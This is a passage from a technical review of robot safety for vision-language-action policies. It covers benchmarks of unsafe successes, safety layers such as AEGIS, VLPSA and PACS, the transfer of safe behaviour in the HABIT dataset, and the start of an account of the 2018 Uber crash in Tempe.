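|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% |
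| GR00T N1.6 | 53.6% | 51.0% | 24.6% |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 51.2% | 30.4% |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 48.9% | 31.1% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% |

The best model completed almost twice as many tasks as the weakest but did not stay within the limits any more often. For every model, nearly half of the successes broke a limit, so a more capable robot produced more unsafe successes. Navigation has a similar problem. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham and Luong (2026) tested six robots that follow spoken-style directions in a simulator that lets them slide along whatever they touch. Between 38.5 and 56.8% of the robots' successful runs included a collision.

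Across all the models and tasks, success and safety were somewhat correlated, mainly because some sets of tasks are harder in both respects. The most successful model was also the safest in only two of the five sets. Skill does offer some protection, since robots that fumble tend to knock things about. Of the failed runs, 58% broke a limit, compared with 22% of the successful ones.

The exact percentages depend on the thresholds Fan and colleagues chose. They allow forces of up to 200 newtons. Halving that limit reduces the share of safe kitchen runs from 49.1% to 26.3%, averaged over nine models, and raising it to 500 newtons increases the share to 76.8%. Two hundred newtons is reasonable for a cupboard door, but it is about three times what ISO/TS 15066 allows for sustained contact with a face, so a robot that passes this test could still injure someone.

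Fan and colleagues wrote eight limits to cover all 58 tasks, along with labels that determine which limits apply to each task. For instance, the labels switch off the limit on tilting when the robot puts a bottle in a wine rack, because the bottle has to tilt. Rules about people could be reused across tasks in the same way. A label for handovers could switch off the half-metre rule for the person receiving the knife.

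The labels didn't remove every conflict. When the task was to take an object from a drawer and put it on the counter, every successful run by every model broke a limit. Either all the models behaved unsafely or the limit doesn't suit the task, and someone has to examine the task to decide which.

Fan and colleagues also used their scores for training. They ran π0.5 1,600 times on one set of tabletop tasks and collected 607 pairs of runs that began in the same position. Both runs in a pair completed the task, but only one stayed within the limits, and they trained the model to prefer that one. Averaged over three repetitions, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while task success fell only slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. A safety signal can therefore improve a robot's behaviour even when it has little left to learn about the task. But the new runs used the same tasks, so the experiment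 doesn't show whether the improvement in safety would carry over to other tasks.

### When not reacting counts as robustness

*Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (Su, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested two vision-language-action models on a soft robot arm, and one of them also on a rigid arm. The tasks were putting food on a plate and feeding someone a marshmallow. During some runs, a person moved freely in the scene. The paper reports that this did not affect the robot's performance as long as nobody covered or interrupted the workspace, and calls this "strong robustness" to human presence.

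That description is right for getting the job done, since a robot that drops an orange whenever someone walks past is useless. But it also means that the robot did not respond to the person walking past. A robot that had correctly determined she was out of harm's way would behave the same as one that had never detected her.

A robot should ignore a bystander in some positions and react to her in others. If a resident is standing at the sink while the arm loads the dishwasher, the arm should carry on. If she puts her hand in the rack, the arm should stop or go round it. A robot that never reacts to people would pass a test of the first case, so researchers need to test both cases, with the same job and the same person.

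The result also seems to conflict with HARP-Bench, where a nearby avatar cut ACT's success by two-thirds. The results may differ because Su and colleagues cropped the camera images around the workspace and kept people out of it, while HARP-Bench's avatars moved about inside the shared space. Su and colleagues also generally judged success from 10 trials per task, too few to detect a modest drop.

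Twice during a feeding run, the researchers then pushed the soft arm away by hand or held it still for about five seconds. Each time, the arm returned to its path afterwards and finished the job. This is useful if someone bumps into the arm by accident. But a person being fed might push the arm away because she is choking or has had enough, and the robot would bring the marshmallow back.

The arm itself was her main protection in this experiment. It weighs 5 kilograms and bends under outside forces whatever its motors are doing, so it can't press hard on anyone. This works without a camera or training, and it works equally well whether the arm is moving an orange or a marshmallow, but it would protect her much less if the gripper held a knife.

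## Do safety layers hold up when added to already trained robot policies?

After training on hundreds of demonstrations with hazards, the robots in LIBERO-Safety still hit an unfamiliar hand in about one run in ten. Instead of more training, developers could add a safety layer to the finished policy. The proof by Oh and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a perfect layer and a policy trained with that layer. A layer added to a finished policy is approximate, and it often has to detect the hazard from camera images.

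In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) trained Octo, a general-purpose robot policy, to play air hockey by imitation and put a safety layer between it and a physical arm. The layer enforced limits that engineers had written by hand, such as keeping the arm from hitting the table and keeping its joints within their range. The robot broke no limits with the layer and scored more often than without it. Without the layer, the violations got worse as training continued, even though the demonstrations were safe. However, the table does not move and the layer was given its exact position, so the experiment did not test perception.

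### From a camera image to a corrected action

AEGIS, the layer presented in *VLSA*, has to locate the hazard itself. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector draws a box around that object in the image.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the contents of the box into points in space. The program discards the fifth of the points furthest from the centre and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
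4. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that encloses those points. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper.
5. A control barrier function limits how fast the gap between the ellipsoids may shrink, and the layer corrects the policy's action if necessary.

AEGIS lets the gripper close a gap at up to ten times the gap's length per second. That is 0.5 metres per second for a gap of 5 centimetres, but only 0.1 metres per second for a gap of 1 centimetre.

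The researchers tested the safety layer with the π0.5 policy on SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 of the simulated tabletop tasks in LIBERO, a widely used benchmark. Each table cell shows the result without the layer, then with it.

| Tasks | Avoided the obstacle | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Varied layouts | 14.0% → 68.0% | 59.3% → 68.5% |
| Varied goals | 20.0% → 76.5% | 60.0% → 82.8% |
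| Varied objects | 18.0% → 71.3% | 57.5% → 72.5% |
| Several steps in a row | 16.5% → 59.8% | 54.3% → 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |

When the layer and policy controlled only the gripper's position and not its rotation, avoidance rose from 18.7% to 77.9%.

AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, but the gripper still hit it in many runs. The proof assumes that the vision-language model names the right object and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. *VLSA* attributes most of the remaining collisions to errors in identifying or enclosing the object, and some to the rest of the arm, which the safety layer doesn't cover.

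These shortcuts would be riskier around people. Discarding the points furthest from the centre of a milk carton removes mostly measurement errors, but doing the same for a resident reaching towards the robot could remove her hand. A layer that picks out a single obstacle also could not protect both the resident and her child.

### Guarding the whole arm

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm against everything the sensors detect. Their program divides the workspace into small cells and marks which are occupied. It then computes a function h that is zero on every surface and positive in free space, by solving Poisson's equation:

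∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with f negative

In one dimension, with two walls a metre apart and f = −2, the solution is h = x(1 − x), so h is 0.25 midway between the walls and 0.09 at 10 centimetres from either one. The layer applies a barrier condition based on h at hundreds of points spread over the arm, and adds points for any object the gripper picks up.

On SafeLIBERO, VLPSA raised avoidance from 23.1% to 91.2% and task success from 49.1% to 55.5%. Without the extra points for held objects, avoidance was only 76.7%. Wilkinson and colleagues also reran AEGIS under their own conditions, telling it which object was the obstacle. The next table splits all the runs into four outcomes, calculated from their averages.

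| Layer | Completed safely | Completed with a collision | Failed without a collision | Failed with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 30.8% | 4.8% | 46.1% |
| AEGIS | 54.4% | 13.7% | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| VLPSA | 52.1% | 3.4% | 39.1% | 5.4% |

Preventing collisions can raise a robot's success rate because collisions often ruin the task. For example, a robot may knock a carton onto the bowl it was supposed to pick up. Without a safety layer, nearly half of all runs failed after a collision, and both layers prevented most of these failures.

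But a layer can also leave the robot stuck. VLPSA prevented about 18 more collisions per hundred runs than AEGIS but did not complete more tasks safely, so most of the runs it kept from colliding ended with the task unfinished. In the tasks with varied objects, success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some of these failures happened because the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the layer kept it from touching. In others, the robot needed a long detour, which a layer that corrects one movement at a time cannot plan. AEGIS sometimes pushed the gripper to heights that were rare in the policy's training data, where the policy behaved erratically.

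Wilkinson and colleagues also tried VLPSA on a physical arm that had to put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The robot completed the task twice while h stayed positive. This was one continuous trial, with no collision rate and no comparison run without the layer. It shows that the system can work near a person, but not how often it fails.

The safety layer in that trial also needed information about the task. It used the task description to identify the banana and the bowl, then removed both from its map of occupied space so that the gripper could touch them. For a handover, it would have to remove the resident's hand from the map at the right moment and add it back afterwards.

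### Hazards that move

AEGIS measures the obstacle's position once, at the start. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extended AEGIS to the wrist and forearm and added a tracker that follows the hazard from one camera image to the next. They tested the extended system with an object that stayed still, circled, went back and forth or moved away.

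Averaged over these conditions, the layer cut collisions from 65.6% of runs to 27.3% and raised safe successes from 29.4% to 50.4%. Overall task success hardly changed, going from 62.9% to 61.4%. The test counted a collision whenever the robot moved the hazard by more than a millimetre. If only runs with recorded contact are counted, the collision rate fell from 53.9% to 13.2%.

Better perception reduced the remaining danger. In runs where the object moved 30 centimetres, the collision rate was 30.3% when the layer never updated its estimate, 22.4% with tracking and 18.4% when it received the object's exact shape and movement. Other weaknesses remain. The barrier condition doesn't include the hazard's speed, and when no action satisfies every constraint, the robot carries out the policy's original action. An engineer would want a safer fallback near a person.

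The objects moved at only 5 centimetres per second. The tracker updated four times a second, so an object moved 1.25 centimetres between updates, but a hand reaching in at 0.4 metres per second would move 10 centimetres. In a separate test, a 5-centimetre error caused by the hazard's movement left only 28% of the layer's benefit. The tracker could update more often, since each update takes about 3 milliseconds, but it also assumes that the hazard keeps the same height and shape, which a reaching hand doesn't.

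In a test with a physical robot arm, someone carried a bottle or box across the arm's path. With the safety layer, the arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs and completed 11 jobs. Without it, the arm touched the object in 11 of 16 runs and completed 13 jobs. The test did not count contact with the person carrying the object.

### Braking instead of swerving

A layer that steers around a hazard can push the robot into positions missing from its training data. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents PACS, a layer that avoids this by keeping the robot on the path its policy chose and changing only its speed. PACS calculates everywhere a person could reach while the robot brakes. If the robot could no longer stop in time, or slow down enough for contact to be harmless, PACS starts braking the robot along the same path.

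The safety layer was tested on a physical arm in three tasks: sorting blocks while a person took some away, taking a block from someone's hand, and feeding. The two policies were a diffusion policy and SmolVLA. Each row covers 30 runs with the layer and 30 without.

| Task and policy | Completed without the layer | Completed with the layer | Time in violation without the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
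| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

With the layer, there were no violations. A violation means that the robot could have hit the person too hard, even if it didn't. With a layer based on a control barrier function instead, the robot completed only 43% of the sorting runs, because the layer often pushed the arm into positions from which the policy couldn't recover.

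This is the strongest evidence that engineers can add a safety layer to a finished policy and then use that policy around people. The handovers show that the layer can allow contact. The feeding success rates come from tests with a printed face. Römer and colleagues also tried feeding a real person but did not report a success rate.

The same method worked in all three tasks, but the limits differed, and someone still has to tell the layer which one applies. Sorting allowed no contact. For a handover, the robot's energy could be at most 0.265 joules if the hand was free to move and 0.014 joules if the robot could trap the hand. For feeding, the limit was 0.001 joules, to protect the eyes. If the moving part of the arm acts like a 3-kilogram weight, these energy limits correspond to speeds of about 42, 10 and 3 centimetres per second.

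PACS also depends on how developers build the policy. Römer and colleagues left speed out of the policy's inputs so that slowing down wouldn't put it in an unfamiliar situation. Braking alone doesn't help with an obstacle that stays put, such as the resident's cup in the dishwasher slot. Römer and colleagues leave planning around such obstacles to future work.

### Training the policy with the layer switched on

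The other solution is to adapt the policy to the safety layer. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a small drone to fly a figure of eight whose edges lay slightly outside the permitted area, so the task constantly pushed the drone towards the limits.

In simulation, a policy trained without the layer scored 222 out of 250 when it flew unrestricted and 200 when the layer was added. Policies trained with the layer also received a penalty for each correction, and the best of them scored 214. It also moved more smoothly, because it no longer kept proposing actions that the layer rejected. On a real drone, where the maximum was 375, training with the layer raised the score from 264 to 316. But a policy trained without the layer, with a simple penalty for leaving the permitted area, reached 312, so most of the gain there didn't require the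 layer during training.

Training with the layer can also make the policy dependent on it. Without the layer, the best policy's score in simulation fell from 214 to 31. With a correction penalty ten times larger, the average score was 211 with or without the layer, but the drone still broke the limits without it. A company that trains a policy and a layer together may therefore have to recheck the policy whenever it changes the layer.

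The layer can also work less well if the policy doesn't train with it. In a simple simulation of an object between two boundaries, Zhang and colleagues trained a layer and a policy at the same time, but left the layer off while the policy practised. The share of safe runs fell from 100% to 97.5%. They suspect that the policy produced more unsafe actions, which filled the layer's training data and made a good layer harder to learn.

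A VLA trained by imitation could get this kind of practice only through further training by trial and error. Braking along the path is more practical for people who want to add a safety layer to a policy they can't retrain.

### Recognising danger and choosing a safe action

A layer can also get alternative plans from the policy. Many VLAs start from random numbers, so running one several times on the same image gives several different plans. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested how much these alternatives could help if the layer could predict each plan's result perfectly.

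Bolla used an exact copy of the simulator as the predictor. If the policy's first plan would break a limit, the layer simulated 15 others and chose the one with the fewest violations. If every plan was unsafe, it also tried lifting the gripper by about 2 centimetres. The limits came mostly from SafeVLA-Bench, so they concerned objects and forces, not people.

The share of safe runs rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points across three policies on LIBERO and one on LIBERO-Plus, a more varied version. On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, π0.5's share of safe runs rose from 70.5% to 94.0%. Its success rate fell from 88% to 83%, but the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%.

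No household robot has an exact simulator of its kitchen, so Bolla also trained neural networks, called critics, to estimate the danger of each plan. Bolla evaluated the critics with two measures of the probability that an unsafe plan gets a higher danger score than a safe one, counting ties as half. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The pooled measure compares plans from all situations, while the within-decision measure compares only the alternatives available at one moment.

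Suppose a robot has four possible plans in each of two situations. When a glass is far away, one plan would knock it over. When the glass is beside the gripper, three would. A critic gives all four plans a danger score of 0.2 in the first situation and 0.8 in the second.

| Comparison of an unsafe plan with a safe one | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe near the glass, safe far away | 9 | 9 |
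| Both near the glass | 3 | 1.5 |
| Both far away | 3 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe far away, safe near the glass | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 12 |

The critic's pooled score is 12/16, or 0.75, because it rates being near the glass as dangerous. Its within-decision score is 0.5 because it doesn't help the robot choose a plan.

Bolla's critics had almost the same problem. Their pooled scores reached 0.864, but a critic that wasn't shown the proposed plan did equally well. Within a single decision, the critics given the plan scored only 0.551 to 0.560. Such a critic could be used to decide when a robot should slow down, but not whether it should move left or right. More varied training data might help, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe plans.

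However, the robot may not need to choose among many plans. When Bolla's layer skipped the ranking and only checked whether lifting the gripper would be safer, it came within 0.8 and 3.5 points of the full layer's safety on the two sets of tasks. Lifting the gripper is a good way to avoid a glass on a table, but a poor one if someone is leaning over the table.

Even the exact simulator would be hard to use on a real robot. When Bolla gave it object positions with a typical error of 3 millimetres, 70% of the safety gain disappeared on one set of tasks and 34% on the other. Checking the alternatives also took 5 to 8 seconds on average, while the robot needed a new decision every quarter of a second. Around people, the simulator would also have to predict what they were about to do.

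### Hazards that geometry cannot express

Distances between objects can't describe every accident. A robot can lift an open bag of sweets without hitting anything and still spill them. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a "latent safety filter" for such cases. A neural network called a world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, z, and predicts how z will change after each action. A classifier, ℓ(z), learns from labelled images to give a negative value when an accident has happened. The layer then computes

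V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

This is the reachability calculation from earlier, applied to predicted images. The layer takes over before V turns negative.

In simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The safety layer reduced toppling from 36% of 50 runs to 20% and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%. In one recorded example, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28.

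Nakamura and colleagues trained the layer for the bag of sweets on 1,300 recorded movements of a physical arm, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. They then used it with a person steering the arm and with two learned policies. The layer didn't interfere with a careful policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. A careless policy often spilled about 85% of the bag. With the layer, it still spilled some sweets in several runs, but less than 5% of the bag in all but one. One layer can therefore work with very different controllers, but this one was trained on only one hazard.

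In *AnySafe* (2025), the safety layer treats many different images as possible accidents during training, so a user can later supply a picture of what the robot should avoid. Developers could then reuse the layer for new hazards without retraining it, as long as the world model can predict them.

That condition is easy to break. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a simulated car's world model on data without right turns, the layer wrongly classified positions as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. The opposite error, classifying unsafe positions as safe, is more dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) explain in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that a world model can make false predictions in unfamiliar situations. The layer may then fail to prevent even the kinds of accident it was trained on.

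Developers can spill sweets 150 times to give a safety layer enough examples, but they can't burn or cut people to collect examples of injuries. A similar layer for preventing injuries would also need a world model that predicts how people move as well as how objects do.

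## Does safe behaviour learned in some tasks carry over to new ones?

If the third view is right, a robot that has learned to behave safely around people in some jobs can also be safe around them in a job it has only practised alone. The best data for testing this come from *HABIT*, a collection of recorded demonstrations in which a person always shares the robot's workspace.

### Sixty tasks with a person at the table

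The collection contains 10,563 recordings (164 hours) of two robot arms that an operator steers with hand controllers. It covers 60 tasks, 20 for each of three human roles. A collaborator does the job together with the robot, for example by lifting objects off a shelf so that the robot can dust it. A coworker does her own part at the same table, such as sorting bottles while the robot sorts cans. A supervisor directs the robot by pointing. The coworker is most like a bystander, because what the robot has to pick up doesn't depend on her.

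The researchers trained two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on six of the tasks, with about 200 demonstrations each. For the four tasks that a robot can do alone, they also trained both models on robot-only demonstrations. Each trained robot then made 20 runs per task with a person present. A run succeeded only if the robot completed every step at the right time and avoided contact.

| Task | Person's role | Success of π0.5 trained with people |
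|---|---|---|
| Lifting dishes while someone lays a napkin | Collaborator | 95% |
| Dusting a shelf | Collaborator | 45% |
| Sorting waste | Coworker | 65% |
| Packing boxes | Coworker | 85% |
| Serving a donut | Supervisor | 95% |
| Storing bread | Supervisor | 70% |

Training with people improved both models' success most in the coworker tasks, where the robot and the person often reached into the same space. It made little difference when π0.5 served donuts, because the instruction already specified which donut to take, so the robot didn't need to see anyone point.

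π0.5 gave way in all 92 encounters that the researchers counted in the two coworker tasks. GR00T N1.6 gave way in 89% of its encounters when sorting waste and 95% when packing boxes. The counts leave out encounters after a run had already gone wrong. Even a perfect record over 92 encounters is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. With two or three encounters per job, that would mean a collision in one of every 11 to 16 jobs.

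### Pausing was not enough

In an early version of the waste-sorting task, the operators paused the arms whenever the person came close. The robot trained on these recordings often collided with her. When the operators pulled the arms back instead, the robot learned to avoid her. *HABIT* gives no collision rates for the two versions, but the difference was large enough that the researchers changed how they recorded the whole collection.

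One likely reason is that a paused arm stays in the space the person is reaching into, so she has to avoid contact herself. The safety layer by Römer and colleagues, which brakes the arm along its planned path, can prevent a hard blow but has the same drawback.

Similarly, when the person in the demonstrations always pointed straight after the instruction, the trained robot started moving before she pointed. When the researchers varied the delay between 0 and 30 seconds, the robot learned to wait for up to four minutes, far longer than in any demonstration.

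Including people in the recordings is therefore not enough, because the robot copies whatever response the operators demonstrate. The people who wrote the operators' instructions set the rule "retreat when a collision is close" for every task. As in the arrangement described at the start, demonstrators follow a common rule and no removable component enforces it. The collection also includes handovers, in which the robot has to reach towards a hand, so a network trained on all of it has examples of when not to retreat.

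### Strangers, new clothes and a second person

The researchers tested π0.5 with people and clothing colours that were not in its training data, because a robot that had learned to avoid only one employee in a black shirt would be of little use in a home.

| Change | Tasks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New clothing colours | All six | 75.8% | 65.0% |
| New people with different builds | All six | 75.8% | 64.2% |
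| New background | Sorting waste | 65% | 65% |
| New background | Storing bread | 70% | 65% |
| Two people instead of one | Sorting waste | 65% | 65% |

Most of the additional failures were handling errors, such as a missed grasp. The robot gave way to strangers about as reliably as before, so its behaviour around people degraded less than its manipulation. The exception was pointing gestures, which it followed less reliably when the person had an unfamiliar build.

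With two people at the table, the robot avoided a collision in 44 of 46 encounters. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time, which never occurs in the training data.

The researchers also retrained π0.5 on recordings with blurred faces. Success changed by at most one run in 20 on any task, and the robot made no more mistakes than before in responding to people. In these six tasks, π0.5 evidently relied on posture and arm movements, not on the glances that supporters of learning safe behaviour within each task expect a network to use. Gaze might still matter in a hallway.

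### Learning a new task from fewer demonstrations

All of these tests used tasks the robot had already learned. To test transfer, the researchers gave π0.5 intermediate training on 41 other tasks from the collection, with up to 100 demonstrations of each. They then taught it to sort waste or dust the shelf from 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations, and compared it with a copy that had not received the intermediate training.

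In waste sorting, the robot with intermediate training did as well after 50 demonstrations as the robot without it did after 200. In shelf dusting, it succeeded in 60% of runs after 100 demonstrations, while the other robot never exceeded 45%, even after 200. With 20 runs each, that is 12 successes against 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The waste-sorting result is better evidence of transfer, though it also rests on small samples.

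The robot may have carried over skill with its arms rather than safe behaviour. The researchers had no public version of π0.5 already trained for this pair of arms, so the intermediate round also gave the robot thousands of examples of how to move them. When they sorted the failures by cause, most of those without this round were errors in handling objects. With it, the robot made far fewer of these errors and also had low rates of collisions and badly timed actions. Intermediate training on the same number of robot-only demonstrations might have helped just as much.

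The new tasks also overlapped with the earlier ones. All the recordings come from one room with ten human participants, and 59 of the 101 types of object appear in more than one task. Most importantly, the demonstrations of the new task included a person. The 50 recordings used to teach a robot to sort waste also showed the correct way to retreat from a coworker, so the robot didn't have to learn this from other tasks. The experiment is evidence of faster learning, which would save developers money, but a household would still need someone to demonstrate each new job with a person present.

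Another experiment suggests that a robot can at least learn object handling and behaviour around people from different demonstrations. The researchers trained π0.5 on a mixture of robot-only and human-present demonstrations, without increasing the total amount of training. On both tasks they tried, sorting waste and storing bread, the mixture worked better than either kind alone, whether or not a person was there. The robot trained only on human-present demonstrations couldn't store bread in an empty room because it kept waiting for someone to point. But both kinds of demonstration covered the same tasks, so the robot trained on the mixture also never had to apply what it had learned about people to a task it had only practised alone.

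### Limits that were too loose for one task and too strict for another

A robot might carry over an explicit set of limits rather than a behaviour. Baert, Leroux and Simoens tested this with simulated robots in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023). They described each moment of an expert's run by the robot's speed, acceleration and distance from hazards in 16 directions. A one-class decision tree, which learns from examples of only one kind (here, safe ones), then draws boxes around the values that occurred. Values outside the boxes are forbidden, and a new robot is penalised for reaching them during training. Afterwards, the method can discard limits that the new robot hardly ever broke, since these probably didn't restrain the expert.

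The robot had to drive to a goal in one task and push a box to a goal in the other. The real rule in both tasks was to keep out of the hazardous areas. The table gives the results for the simpler of two robots, averaged over ten repetitions. Cost measures how much the robot broke the real rule.

| Limits learned from | Task the robot then trained on | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driving | 13.9 | 27.9 |
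| Pushing | Driving | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Pushing | Pushing | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Driving | Pushing | 0.6 | 54.5 |

The robot rarely entered a hazard when it drove with the limits learned from pushing, but it hardly ever reached its goal. When it pushed with the limits learned from driving, it broke the real rule twice as much, with no benefit.

Learned limits carried over better between robots than between tasks. When the simpler robot used limits learned from a car-like robot doing the same task, its reward was still 12.2, though its cost rose to 41.0. Limits carried over less well from the simpler robot to the car-like one, whose reward fell from 15.1 to 4.9.

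The home robot could have the same problem. Suppose an expert always keeps the stopping distance calculated earlier from the industrial standard. When carrying laundry, the robot drives at up to 1 metre per second and stays at least 1.09 metres from the resident. When carrying tea, it drives at up to 0.5 metres per second and stays at least 1.34 metres away. A tree that receives only speeds and distances would learn two different sets of limits from the same rule. Under the laundry limits, the robot could carry tea at 1 metre per second just 1.09 metres from the resident, although it would need 2.56 metres to stop. Under the tea limits, it could carry laundry at only half the expert's top speed.

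The failure arises because a demonstration shows what an expert did in one job but not why, so it doesn't prove that safety itself differs between tasks. Multi-task inverse constraint learning addresses part of this problem by comparing several jobs, and adding the robot's load to the tree's inputs would address the rest of it in the tea example. Baert and colleagues also had poor demonstrations, because even robots trained with the real rule learned to push the box badly. Better experts might have produced less misleading demonstrations.

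### Safety training for VLAs

Recent work on VLAs mostly tests new arrangements of objects in familiar tasks. *SafeDojo* trains a VLA with obstacles close to the object it has to pick up, then tests it with obstacles further away, in the path of the arm. With the familiar placement, the robot completed 8.25 percentage points more runs without a collision than the best competing method. With the new placement, it did only about as well as the best method that trains without a video model. If an advantage shrinks when an obstacle moves, developers shouldn't assume that it will carry over to a new task.

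The same type of safety training can have opposite effects on different tasks. In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 extra training on examples of avoiding obstacles. They compared this with their own method, which leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small second network to follow the VLA's planned path while steering round obstacles. The table shows how often the simulated robot finished without a collision when the obstacles stood still.

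| Task | Original π0.5 | Extra training on avoidance | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 3.3% | 28.5% | 52.2% |
| Putting objects in a container | 0.0% | 0.7% | 57.8% |
| Stacking cubes | 17.3% | 0.6% | 51.4% |

Extra training helped the robot pick up a cube but nearly eliminated its ability to stack cubes safely. The second network did well in all three tasks, but its training rewarded it for completing the task, and a "teacher" version of the network also received the position of the object to be moved. Zou and colleagues show that one training method suits several tasks, not that a network trained once works in a task it has never seen. The same is true of Tayal and Nambi's method, which reduced safety costs by 57% on average over five benchmarks.

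A much simpler component did carry over. When a robot performs one skill after another, the first may leave a drawer open in the path of the second. *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (2026) presents a predictor of such collisions with five adjustable numbers. It measures how much the space the arm will sweep through overlaps with whatever the previous skill moved. After training on cases with one displaced object, it scored 0.971 on cases with several, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A method that memorised which pairs of skills collide scored 0.790. Without the overlap measurement, the predictor did no better than guessing.

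This result favours a common safety layer, since in every task two solid objects can't occupy the same space. But unlike a drawer, which stays where the robot left it, the resident may reach into the overlap after the robot has checked.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

*HABIT* lists the decisive test as future work. Researchers would train a robot on many tasks with people, teach it a new task from robot-only data, and check whether it still behaves well around people. No published study appears to have done this. Zhou and colleagues took robots trained on robot-only data and tested them around a simulated person, but those robots had never learned about people from other tasks.

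Training a robot on something new might make it forget what it learned earlier. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a VLA to hold still whenever it was told to do one forbidden task. When they trained it only on holding still, its success on the permitted tasks fell from 99.2% to zero in one set and from 94.2% to zero in another. When they mixed in demonstrations of the permitted tasks, success was still 96.9% and 93.1%. In the missing experiment, the robot could lose safe behaviour rather than task skills, because 200 demonstrations in an empty room could erase its habit of retreating. Mixing in older recordings with people might preserve it.

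A convincing version would compare at least five groups of robots:

| Intermediate training on other tasks | Demonstrations of the new task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| With people | Robot only | The main test |
| Robot only | Robot only | Shows how much comes from practice with the arms |
| None | Robot only | Shows how a robot behaves if it has never trained with people |
| With people | With people | Shows the best result to expect |
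| With people | Robot only, mixed with recordings of people in the other tasks | Tests whether mixing prevents forgetting |

For a fair comparison, the two kinds of intermediate training would have to cover the same tasks in equal amounts. That rules out collaborator tasks, because nobody can record them without a partner.

The person also has to get in the robot's way, which the nearby avatar in HARP-Bench rarely did. Researchers should therefore keep only situations in which a robot that can't detect people would hit her. The person should follow a fixed script and not know which robot she is facing, because she might otherwise make more room for one she distrusts. She should also reach in at different stages of the task. Liu and colleagues found that some robots trained not to turn on a stove left it off when they started the task from the beginning, but turned it on nearly every time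 when they took over partway through.

Researchers need to count collisions separately from dropped objects. They would also need about 75 encounters per group to reliably distinguish a collision rate of 5% of encounters from one of 20%. At two encounters per run, that is roughly 38 runs, almost twice as many as *HABIT* used for each task.

Finally, the test should include a new task in which retreating is wrong. A robot could practise the movements for handing over a cup with nobody present, by placing the cup on a stand, and then face a person who holds out her hand for the cup. If the robot backed away, it would have learned to avoid people without learning when they want it to come closer.

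## What failures of self-driving cars show about modular and end-to-end design

Few robot arms have worked among strangers outside a laboratory, so there are few accidents to study. Self-driving cars have shared streets with pedestrians for years, and investigators can review a car's logs second by second after a serious crash.

Driving should also be one of the easier jobs in which to separate safety from the task. A car only has to get from one place to another, and it should never touch a pedestrian, so the failure set can stay the same on every trip. Its brakes work much the same whatever it is carrying. Traffic law sets out who gives way, and the car can nearly always brake as a fallback. A home robot has to hand over knives, carry tea and reach past people's hands, with no equivalent of the highway code. If separate safety components have problems in cars, they will probably have problems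 in homes too, but success in cars is weaker evidence that they would work in homes.

### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The account below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

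Uber's system was modular. One part used cameras, radar and a laser scanner to detect objects and label each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Another part forecast each object's path from its label and past positions, and the planner steered the car to avoid the forecast paths. For instance, the system forecast that a vehicle would continue along its lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Whenever an object's label changed, the forecasting part discarded the object's past positions.

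| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two forecasts |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
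| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

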